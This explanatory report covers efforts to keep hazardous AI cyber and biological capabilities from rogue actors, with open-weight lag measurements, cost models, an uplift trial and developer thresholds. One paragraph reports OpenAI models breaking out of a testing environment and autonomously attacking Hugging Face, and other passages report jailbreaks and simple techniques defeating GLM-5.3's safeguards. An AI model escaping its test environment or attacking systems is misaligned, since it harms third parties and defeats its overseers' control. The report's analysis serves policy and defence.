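# Keeping dangerous AI capabilities from rogue actors, and why the work does not end

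## What has to be kept from whom, and how it spreads

AI nonproliferation is the effort to stop or slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities to more people, groups and governments. The term comes from arms control, where it refers to the treaties and export rules meant to limit who has nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. AI developers do part of this work by choosing what to release and to whom. Governments do much of the rest by testing models, licensing exports of computer chips and writing laws. Nobody proposes to restrict most of what AI models can do, such as translation or tax advice. The concern is with hazardous capabilities, which are those that would let a user cause mass harm.

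### Two hazardous capabilities

The cases that come up most are attacks on computer networks and help with biological weapons.

Taking over an organisation's network can occupy skilled people for days. A model with this capability does most of the work by itself once a user has given it a target and access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, measures this capability on a simulated corporate network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete all 32. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The simulated network had no defenders watching it and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the result applies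 to small, badly protected businesses and doesn't show how the model would do against a well-guarded one. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system. A later version completed that one too, in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

In biology the model acts more like an expert adviser, answering questions, planning laboratory work and suggesting why an experiment failed. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that by December 2025 models were outperforming PhD-level experts at all three. Models can also help a beginner choose and operate specialist biological software, which is the main worry in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*,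 from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, compared AI agents (models that carry out tasks as well as answer questions) with PhD biologists on some of the computer-based steps in work with viral DNA. The agents matched or beat the biologists on well-documented procedures but performed less consistently on tasks that required creativity. Someone using a model would still have to obtain materials and succeed in a laboratory.

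In both cases, the important measure for policy is uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the AI system than with their other resources. A model that repeats what a search engine would return provides no uplift. Uplift also depends on who is using the system. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black write that biosecurity specialists originally divided the problem into two parts. Chatbots would make novices more capable, and specialised biological models would extend what experts could do. They think AI agents that write software undermine this division, because such agents could help people modify or build the specialised models.

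Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break the harm to expect from catastrophic terrorism into three factors:

expected harm = attempt rate × success rate × severity

They judge that AI help with planning will probably raise both the attempt rate, because more people become capable of trying, and the success rate, because plans get better. They rate an increase in severity as only a realistic possibility, because major physical barriers to carrying out an attack remain. These judgments cover the direction of each change but not its size. They also all assume that attackers get access to capable systems, which nonproliferation tries to prevent.

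### Rogue actors, and why threats work less well on them

A rogue actor is a person, group or government that would use a hazardous capability maliciously or recklessly and is hard to deter. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) have in mind "terrorist groups and small pariah states". Kyle Chan, in the Brookings collection *AI risks from non-state actors*, also counts criminal organisations and lone individuals.

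Governments restrain one another largely by threat. A state considering an attack has territory and an economy to lose and leaders who want to survive, and its victim can often work out who was responsible. Hendrycks and colleagues expect threats to keep the great powers from the most reckless AI projects too, because each could sabotage the other's. They consider rogue actors less predictable, and conclude that states can use deterrence to limit their rivals' intent but have to limit the capabilities of rogue actors.

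A terrorist group may be hard to deter because it may have no territory to lose and some of its members may expect to die. Criminals fear prison only if someone can identify them, and AI may make attacks harder to trace. Chan warns that an attacker could even make an attack look as though it came from another country. Pariah states don't fit neatly among rogue actors, since they have leaders and land to lose like any other state, but North Korea has still taken billions through cyber intrusions and cryptocurrency theft.

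Careless developers are a different problem because they can cause harm that nobody intended. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to share, detected an autonomous attack on its systems. Days later OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*). The models had broken out of a testing environment (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue*). Calling OpenAI a rogue actor would stretch the term, but no threat of retaliation could have stopped an attack that no person had ordered. The same accident could happen to a developer with much weaker security. Fines and liability can make a company more careful beforehand, but that pressure is slower and less certain.

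The recorded cases so far are mostly crimes on a familiar scale. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 289 reported cyberattacks since January 2023 with stated or credibly suspected AI use, 177 of them in 2026 up to 17 November. AI assisted a human attacker in 197 cases and ran the attack on its own in 25. The database includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported, so part of the rise may come from increased attention. In a typical recent case, a ransomware attack on a group of UK schools in September 2026 combined human and AI work and ended in the theft of financial data (Coker, 2026, *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate Compromise*). For terrorism, *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published at West Point, cites a tracker kept by the organisation Tech Against Terrorism, which lists more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI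 gave operational help, linked to more than 70 deaths.

Sceptics read this record as evidence of gradual change. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* expects terrorists to rely on commercial and open tools, with results that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". *Guardrails Under Test* accepts most of that reasoning but draws the opposite lesson, because a freely downloadable model without safeguards is exactly the kind of cheap, adaptable tool that terrorists have tended to prefer. The two positions are compatible, since if terrorists mostly adopt what is already common, the danger they pose depends on which capabilities become common. Mass harm of the kind nonproliferation is meant to prevent remains a forecast, but the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* observes that government institutes, and developers in their own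 reports, now treat it as credible.

### Weights, hosting, compute and safeguards

A model's abilities are in its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Hendrycks and colleagues compare the weights to the connections between brain cells. The weights are stored in one or more files, which can be copied perfectly. Anyone with a copy can run and alter the model without the developer's knowledge.

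With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company, and customers send requests over the internet. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a spectrum of arrangements, from systems that only the company's own staff can use to releases that include the training data and code. Open weights have real uses. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* mentions private hosting that sends no data back to a provider, adaptation to special tasks, and safety research that requires looking inside a model.

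Someone who has a model's weights still needs compute to run it, and this computing power comes mostly from specialised chips. Training a model takes far more. Hendrycks and colleagues report a correlation above 95 percent between the compute that went into a model and its scores on standard tests, and note that chips, unlike ideas, are physical objects that officials can count. The largest open-weight models are too big for home hardware. *Guardrails Under Test* calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property", because anyone with the money can run the model on bigger machines and sell access to it.

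Safeguards are technical measures for refusing, blocking or reporting dangerous use of a model. Developers build some into the weights by training the model to decline harmful requests. Others operate outside the model, such as input and output filters, account monitoring and bans, and work only while the developer controls access. AISI points out that publishing the weights permanently removes these outside measures, and that people who have the weights can often undo the trained refusals easily.

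### Five routes of spread

Publication is the simplest route. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, put its model Kimi K3 online on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model between those dates. CAISI (2026) reports that it reached step 17 on average on the 32-step network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models, and finished once in ten attempts. Its safeguards did not prevent it from attempting offensive work. Few of the people who download such a model will misuse it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users lack the skill or the incentive to remove safeguards and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors, while the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) stresses the well-resourced ones. Still, the *International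 AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) refers to numerous open-weight models that people had modified to perform harmful tasks or to disable safeguards.

A rogue actor can also misuse a model as a customer. This requires getting past the safeguards, either with a jailbreak or by hiding the purpose of the work. The developer still has some advantages, since it can see the account, close it and fix the weakness, and the user gets answers but not the model.

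Stealing a model's weights gives the thief everything that publishing them would. The thief may be an outside hacker, or an employee acting for money, under pressure from a foreign government, or out of a belief that AI should be free for everyone. A government would probably keep stolen weights to itself, but an employee who believes AI should be free may post them online for anyone to download.

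Distillation transfers some of a strong model's abilities to another model by training it on the strong model's outputs, without copying the strong model's file. It is also an ordinary engineering technique, so harmful uses can be hard to tell from legitimate ones. The most valuable outputs include the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move such reasoning between models, which could have made copying cheaper. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's uneven results, but this is conjecture.

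Finally, another developer can independently train a model with the same capability. AISI expected this when it tested Mythos Preview, and by late July four publicly released hosted models had completed the simulated takeover, two of them in most of their attempts. AISI has also tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting access to the original tools will achieve less.

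Spread by one of these routes can lead to spread by another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises the possibility that malicious actors could study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in a similar hosted one. A developer who distils a hosted model may also publish the resulting model.

### The three-part scheme

Hendrycks and colleagues divide the response into three parts, modelled on controls over weapons of mass destruction. Compute security means knowing where advanced AI chips are and keeping them from rogue actors, through export licences, inspections and chips that report their own location. Information security protects model weights and research ideas from hackers and insiders. AI security covers both safeguards on models the public can use and know-your-customer checks, in which the provider verifies who a user is and what they want the system for.

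The scheme follows the stages of building and running a model, so it matches the routes only roughly.

| Route | What the rogue actor gets | What the original developer can do afterwards | Relevant part of the scheme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | The whole model | Almost nothing | Information security; compute security, because running it takes chips |
| Misuse of a hosted model | Answers and actions, while access lasts | Close the account, repair the safeguard | AI security |
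| Theft | The whole model | Little | Information security; compute security |
| Distillation | A different model with some of the abilities | Cut off further copying | AI security; compute security, because training the copy takes chips |
| Independent training | A model of the new developer's own | Nothing | Compute security; secrecy about research ideas |

Information security here includes publication because Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement never to release the weights of certain models, such as those that match an expert virologist. They think such a release could be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely than a superpower to build a biological weapon. They therefore want security good enough to stop well-funded terrorists and ideological insiders. They think keeping out the most capable states would take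 years and drive away the foreign researchers American companies depend on.

The scheme is weakest against independent training. Better security at one company does nothing to stop a competitor who has chips and knows the methods from training its own model, and the number of chips needed for a given capability keeps falling.

### Two claims to test

The case for this work depends partly on the claim that controls on these routes can delay the spread of a hazardous capability long enough to justify them. AISI describes the benefit as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best hosted models can act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. The claim would be wrong if new developers would reach the capability just as soon regardless of what anyone did about theft or publication. Some critics also dispute that restricting access is the right aim.

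The other claim is that the delay runs out unless people keep renewing it. Less than four months after Mythos Preview was announced, anyone could download a model able to complete the same simulated takeover, though only once in ten attempts. During those months the strongest models also moved on to harder tasks, so whoever runs the controls has to hold back an old capability that now costs attackers less, and also assess a new one. Hendrycks and colleagues class coordinating nonproliferation among countries and checking customers' identities as "wicked" problems, in which each attempted solution can create new difficulties and the work has to keep adapting. They would be wrong about that if governments could set some control once, perhaps on chips, and never have to revise it.

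## Estimating how long a capability can be held back

How long a hazardous capability can be kept from rogue actors depends on how fast the cost of building an AI model with that capability falls, and on how soon someone who can already afford to build one publishes it. A simple economic model describes the falling cost. There is no such model for the timing of publication, but several organisations have measured how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones.

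### Why reproducing a capability gets cheaper

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, start from the money that a developer spends on computing power for training, which they call i. Chips turn that money into a number of calculations, b. How many calculations a dollar buys depends on the hardware, so they write

b = f_h(i)

Training then turns the calculations into performance, p. How much performance comes out depends on the training methods, or algorithms:

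p = f_a(b)

Together these give

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a language model predicts the next word in text it has not seen. A fixed sum of money buys more performance every year, because newer chips do more calculations per dollar and better methods need fewer calculations to reach the same performance.

Pilz and colleagues separate this improvement into two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys higher performance. On a graph of performance against spending, the access effect is how far the curve moves to the left, and the performance effect is how far it moves up.

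They illustrate this with three imaginary actors who have different budgets, none large enough at first to afford Capability X. As efficiency improves, the actor with the largest budget gets it first. The others get it later without spending more, because the price has fallen to what they can afford. By then the biggest spender has moved past Capability X, and if a more dangerous capability lies beyond it, that actor will probably find it first too.

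The model is less useful for predicting when a hazardous capability will appear. Pilz and colleagues note that performance rises smoothly while capabilities can emerge abruptly, so a forecast of next year's performance can't be used to predict which new abilities will come with it. The basic version also assumes that compute mainly determines what an AI system can do, and that every actor benefits equally from better chips and methods. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that, in practice, a large training run also takes talented engineers. A terrorist group with enough money but no engineers would take longer to gain a capability than the model implies.

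### Frontier targets and fixed-capability targets

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner uses the same trends to separate two aims that people often confuse. A frontier target covers whichever models are most advanced at the time. A government that wants to know how fast AI is progressing has a frontier target and only has to watch the few developers with the largest computing clusters. A fixed-capability target covers one set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice attack the power grid. As that ability gets cheaper, the government has to watch more people every year.

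Toner illustrates the difficulty by imagining that a small nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium, at lower and lower levels of enrichment. At first, inspectors would only have to track large stocks and advanced enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anybody with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The controls would become more invasive and less effective at the same time. Toner thinks AI has developed this way, although nuclear technology has not. She writes that a task that needs a world-class computing cluster will often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later.

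When a hazardous capability first appears, only frontier models have it, so rules for the largest developers are enough. They stop being enough once smaller developers catch up. This is why Toner considers export controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She opposes trying to withhold a fixed capability indefinitely, but supports limited efforts to delay its spread because they lengthen what she calls the adaptation buffer, the time society has to prepare.

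### How many years a falling price allows

How soon the uranium problem arises for AI depends on the rate at which costs fall. Take an invented case in which reproducing some hazardous capability costs $100 million in the year it first appears. If the cost falls by a factor of r every year, an actor with a budget of B dollars has to wait

t = log(100,000,000 / B) / log(r) years

If a capability costs $100 million, an actor with $100,000 can't afford it until the cost falls a thousandfold. That takes 3 years if the cost falls tenfold a year, and about 6.3 years if it falls threefold a year.

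| Budget | Wait if the cost falls tenfold a year | Wait if the cost falls threefold a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $10 million | 1 year | 2.1 years |
| $1 million | 2 years | 4.2 years |
| $100,000 | 3 years | 6.3 years |

The formula can also be used to estimate how much delay a control adds. If a control makes the project ten times more expensive for a rogue actor, perhaps by forcing it to buy smuggled chips, the wait grows by one year at the faster rate and 2.1 years at the slower one. This is a one-time gain, and to add the same delay again, the government would have to make the project another ten times more expensive.

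Past training costs fell at close to the slower rate. Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, which works out at a fall of nearly fourfold a year. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about threefold a year. The rates they cite for the separate causes are consistent with this. Chips doubled in calculations per dollar about every two years, and better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, which together make about 3.6-fold a year. These figures are all historical, however, and none covers the large models that worry governments today.

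The cost of training limits who can build a model. Once someone has a model, how much harm they can afford to attempt depends on the cost of running it, which is already low for some kinds of hacking. Lee (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, a study for Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The model worked backwards from published security fixes for the Firefox browser to build functioning attacks on six versions that had not yet received them, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

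The waits in the table apply only to an actor who trains a model from scratch. A rogue actor can instead use a model that a richer developer has published. Companies such as Moonshot AI can pay for large training runs years before any terrorist group could, and once they release the weights, the group pays nothing for the training. For most rogue actors, the wait therefore depends less on their own budgets than on the budget of the best-funded developer willing to publish, and it has been a matter of months.

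### Measuring the lag in hacking ability

AISI measures the open-weight lag by finding the closed model whose results an open-weight model matches, then counting the months between the two releases. In July 2026 it did this for DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking ability of any open-weight model when it was released.

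AISI tested the models on 70 short tasks and on the simulated networks. Each task covered a specific skill, such as finding a weakness in a website. A technically minded beginner could usually solve the 18 easiest tasks, and the 8 hardest call for more than ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. The simulated networks included the 32-step one, which each model attacked ten times. Each of these attacks could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write.

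| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model with similar results | Lag | Cost, open against closed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months | $6.12 against $15.17 a task |
| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months | $46 against $85 a run |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | $0.28 against $12.50 a task |
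| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | None; it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months | $1.19 against $85 a run |

AISI bases its overall estimate of 4 to 7 months on the better model, GLM-5.2. Its earlier internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025 gave an estimate of 6 to 10 months. The costs per task cover only tasks that both models solved every time, and all the costs are based on the developers' advertised prices.

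AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it had only a few networks. It is also hard to tell whether a model that gets stuck halfway through a network lacked the skill for that step or lost track of a long task. AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. It cautions against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, so the lag it estimated can't be used as an estimate for biology.

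The joint British and American test of Kimi K3 in the same month made the gap look much greater. Besides the simulated network, CAISI and AISI used a public test of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's code, which scores how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. The leading American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The American models ran code of their own choosing on the target, the most serious outcome, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so for none. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. They called their results preliminary, and their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability rested on this one test.

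Kimi K3 had improved on GLM-5.2, but the gap between open-weight and closed models looked wider because the closed models had just moved a long way ahead. Epoch AI found that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were both far above the earlier trend. After the July attack on Hugging Face, it wrote that open-weight models could not yet hack at this level.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported at the end of September that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated attacks from start to finish on its own, about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview as the first model able to do so. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu AI, but Epoch AI's estimate is only slightly longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed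 models of 6 to 7 months earlier, a result that Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* in October. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* gives a lag of 5.7 months for the older GLM-5.

A single measurement of the lag can therefore be misleading. The lag looks long just after a closed model has jumped ahead and short just after a strong open-weight release. A government that planned around only the July results for Kimi K3 would have expected more time than it got.

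AISI ran its next comparison in December, on three new simulated networks with better security. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) reports that the two models did about equally well. Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and its weights in November, so the lag was four months to the hosted version and five to the downloadable one. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held".

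*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two models had the same tools and no internet connection. AISI turned off Mythos 5's safeguards and used Kimi K3.1 Pro as Moonshot supplied it. The easiest network met baseline security guidance and had antivirus software on every machine. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic's Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack on that network in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42.

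There were too few attempts to show that the open-weight model is better, and these networks, like the earlier ones, had no human defenders. Still, Moonshot had said that it cut hacking data before releasing the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). If the model that AISI tested had been through the same cut, it kept a great deal of hacking ability.

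Neither model completed the hardest of the three networks. AISI had reported the week before that two closed OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, had completed it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

The lag is a little shorter for general ability than for hacking. Epoch AI measures it with an index that combines many tests, and finds an average of four months since January 2026. Its earlier estimate was three months. The Decoder suggests that hacking might trail further behind because Anthropic's filters block advanced questions about attacks, so a developer who trains a model on Claude's answers would collect few examples of that kind. If this is right, safeguards on hosted models also slow copying, but nobody has tested it.

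All these figures measure the whole lag, including any part that controls didn't cause. Open-weight developers might trail by several months even without controls, simply because they have less compute. None of the published measurements compare the lag with and without a control, so they can't show how much a control contributes. They support only the narrower conclusion that defenders currently have about four to seven months between seeing a hacking ability in a closed model and facing it in one that anyone can download.

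### A steady lag still releases stronger abilities

Even if open-weight models trail closed ones by a constant lag, the capabilities available to everyone keep improving. If the lag is always five months, anyone can download a model today that matches the best closed models of five months ago. If F(t) is the capability of the closed frontier at time t and L is the lag, the capability available to everyone is F(t − L), which follows the same growth curve as the frontier with a delay of L.

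AISI measures this growth by estimating how long a human expert would need for the hacking tasks that a model can complete alone four times out of five. In November 2025 it calculated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat that trend, as *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports. Over a year, the tasks become nearly three times longer at the 8-month rate and nearly six times longer at the 4.7-month rate. If the lag stays constant, the public models show the same growth five months later.

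Between July and December 2026, AISI's estimate of the lag hardly changed, while the best downloadable models went from stalling at step 11 of the 32-step network to completing attacks on better-protected networks. Each time, defenders have roughly the same number of months to solve a harder problem. If repairing the nation's hospital networks takes two years, a five-month lag is never enough on its own, so defenders have to start before the capability appears.

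### Why the work has to be repeated

Falling cost is only one reason why controls wear out. The others would remain even if it stopped.

- Reproducing a known capability gets cheaper. In the invented case above, a rule that covers only projects costing $100 million or more misses a project with the same result a year later, even at the slower rate.
- New hazards appear at the frontier. The largest developers keep reaching abilities that no existing rule mentions, and somebody has to test for them and decide whether they are dangerous.
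- Better tools make models that are already out more capable. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* describes an experiment that gave GPT-5.3 Codex another try at the tasks it had failed, with a limit of 10 million tokens. The length of task it could complete half the time rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours of expert work, although the model itself had not changed. A safety assessment made under the smaller limit would have been out of date.
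- People break safeguards. In their simulated tests, Fasano and colleagues got past those of GLM-5.3 between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. A company that hosts its model can repair a weakness, and then has to look for the next one.
- More developers reach the capability. Agreements and inspections that covered three companies have to cover ten, and a single company that publishes its weights can undo the restraint of the others.
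- Leaks are permanent. After one, all that governments can still do is defend against that model and try to protect the next.

These reasons require different kinds of work. A developer can respond to a broken safeguard in days, and a government can change a legal threshold every year or two, but nobody can reverse a leak.

### Would a growing lead change the outlook?

The biggest developers are spending more every year, and Pilz and colleagues expect this to widen their advantage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

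The argument holds for frontier capabilities. If only a handful of companies can afford the largest training runs, governments know whom to watch, and new hazards will probably appear first where officials can ask about them. But the argument fails for a fixed capability, because one company's spending doesn't make it more expensive for another to reach last year's level. The lead in chips also hasn't produced a long lag so far. The open-weight models that AISI tested in July and December all came from China, and their lag was shorter than what AISI had measured through most of 2025.

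Secrecy might add more delay. The basic model assumes that everybody has the same training methods, but a leading company can keep a better method to itself, so that outsiders need more compute for the same result. As a rough estimate from the formula, a method that halves the cost of training, if nobody else learns it, delays an outsider by about seven and a half months when costs fall threefold a year and by about three and a half when they fall tenfold. That is a useful amount compared with a lag of four to seven months. But other researchers may discover the method on their own or hear about it from a former employee, and the company would need a steady supply of new secrets to keep the same lead. The measured lags also reflect whatever secrecy the companies already practise, so only additional secrecy would lengthen them.

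Progress could also reach a ceiling. Pilz and colleagues give the example of programs that read handwritten digits, which have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s and so have almost no room to improve. Near a ceiling, the leaders gain little from better chips and methods, and everyone else catches up. If hacking ability had such a limit, the search for new hazards in that field would eventually end, but defenders could no longer count on having stronger models than attackers.

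Models' hacking ability shows little sign of reaching a ceiling yet. Several models can now complete the 32-step network, so that test can no longer distinguish the best models, but when AISI built harder tests, newer models completed those too. A limit seems more plausible in biology, because a model's advice can't replace the materials and laboratory skill that an attacker still needs. How much that limit would protect people depends on whether the advice already available is good enough to cause mass harm.

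## Deciding which capabilities to restrict, and revisiting the decision

Almost every hazardous capability has legitimate uses. People who defend networks also use the skills for breaking into them, and much of the knowledge behind a biological weapon comes from ordinary medical research. Restricting a capability therefore hinders legitimate work too, and whoever imposes the restriction needs a way to decide when the danger justifies it. Developers do most of this work themselves, although some laws now require parts of it. Doing it properly takes six steps.

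1. Name the threat. "Biology" is too broad to test. "A person with a basic science education makes a known biological weapon" is specific enough, because it identifies the user, the act and the harm.
2. Set a threshold, meaning the amount of help that would justify a restriction. A developer that waits until it has seen the scores can always put the threshold just above them.
3. Test the model without its safeguards and with the tools that a determined user would have.
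4. Compare the results with what the same people can do using search engines, textbooks and models already in circulation. The difference is the uplift.
5. Decide whether to open the capability to everyone, block it, limit it to vetted users or hold back the whole model.
6. Write down which events will trigger a new test and which would end the restriction.

### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Most biology tests for AI models consist of written questions, which can't show whether a beginner with a model would succeed in the laboratory. To find out, researchers can run an uplift trial, in which they randomly assign people to work with or without AI, give both groups the same tasks and compare the results.

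*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, run between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. One group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. Nobody taught either group the methods. Participants had to find a procedure, pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and do the work by hand. The three core tasks, out of five, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together they stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

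Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. The estimate is this imprecise because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a true doubling of the odds only 36 percent of the time.

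Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 68.8 percent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 percent in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also grew cells about six days sooner and was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They designed that analysis after the main results were in, so it deserves less weight.

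The chat records help explain why models that do well on written tests were not more useful. In the DNA task, the models often supplied wrong sequences and materials, and beginners may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, probably because a video, unlike text, can show how to handle cells. Two in five people in the AI group never uploaded a photograph to a model.

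### What the trial means for later models

The trial is good evidence about beginners using mid-2025 models, but it doesn't establish a limit for later models. The wrong DNA sequences came from the model, and Hong and colleagues point to newer systems specialised in biology that make fewer such errors. Improving a model's written answers may not, however, overcome beginners' clumsiness in the lab. The team warns against using the result as a worst-case estimate or applying it to models combined with extra tools. The trial was easier than reality in one respect, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one project.

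It also measured averages. A terrorist group doesn't need its average recruit to succeed, so it matters how much AI helps the most able few, and nine finishers are too few to measure that.

A repeat with current models would have to be much bigger. By the usual formula, it would need at least 350 people in each group to have a 90 percent chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 percent. It would also be slow. Hong and colleagues published six months after their last session, when newer models were already out. Trials like this can show that a threshold is in the wrong place, but a developer can't run one before every release and has to rely on quicker tests.

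### Two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic's thresholds are part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, defines the two levels. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could functionally replace the rare experts whose scarcity is the main limit on developing new weapons. The laboratory trial bears only on CB-1, because it involved no experts and nothing new.

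Anthropic has made the CB-1 judgement cautiously. Its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 records that the company could not rule out dangerous uplift and therefore released the model under stricter safeguards. By 2026 the judgement had become routine. Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as CB-1 in July and did the same for Claude Opus 5.5 in that model's September system card. Cheaper models have also gained the capability. In June Anthropic considered the uplift from Claude Sonnet 5, a less capable model, to be limited, though with some uncertainty. It later treated the successor, Sonnet 5.5, as CB-1 and released it with the same biological and chemical protections as Opus 5.

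Anthropic has not placed any of these models at CB-2. In 2026 it judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 did not reach that level, and it kept its existing biological safeguards. Doubt about the lower threshold, CB-1, had led it to add new safeguards in 2025, so the burden of proof differs between the two levels. That may be defensible, because safeguards meant for CB-1 probably block much of the work that matters for CB-2.

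The evidence on Mythos 5.2, released in November, is harder to interpret. Participants used the model on two demanding research problems, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare-earth elements, and graders scored their reports. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the main results in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best one came from a team of specialists. Anthropic found the model very good at reviewing literature and at computation, but poor at judging what was new and which technical details mattered.

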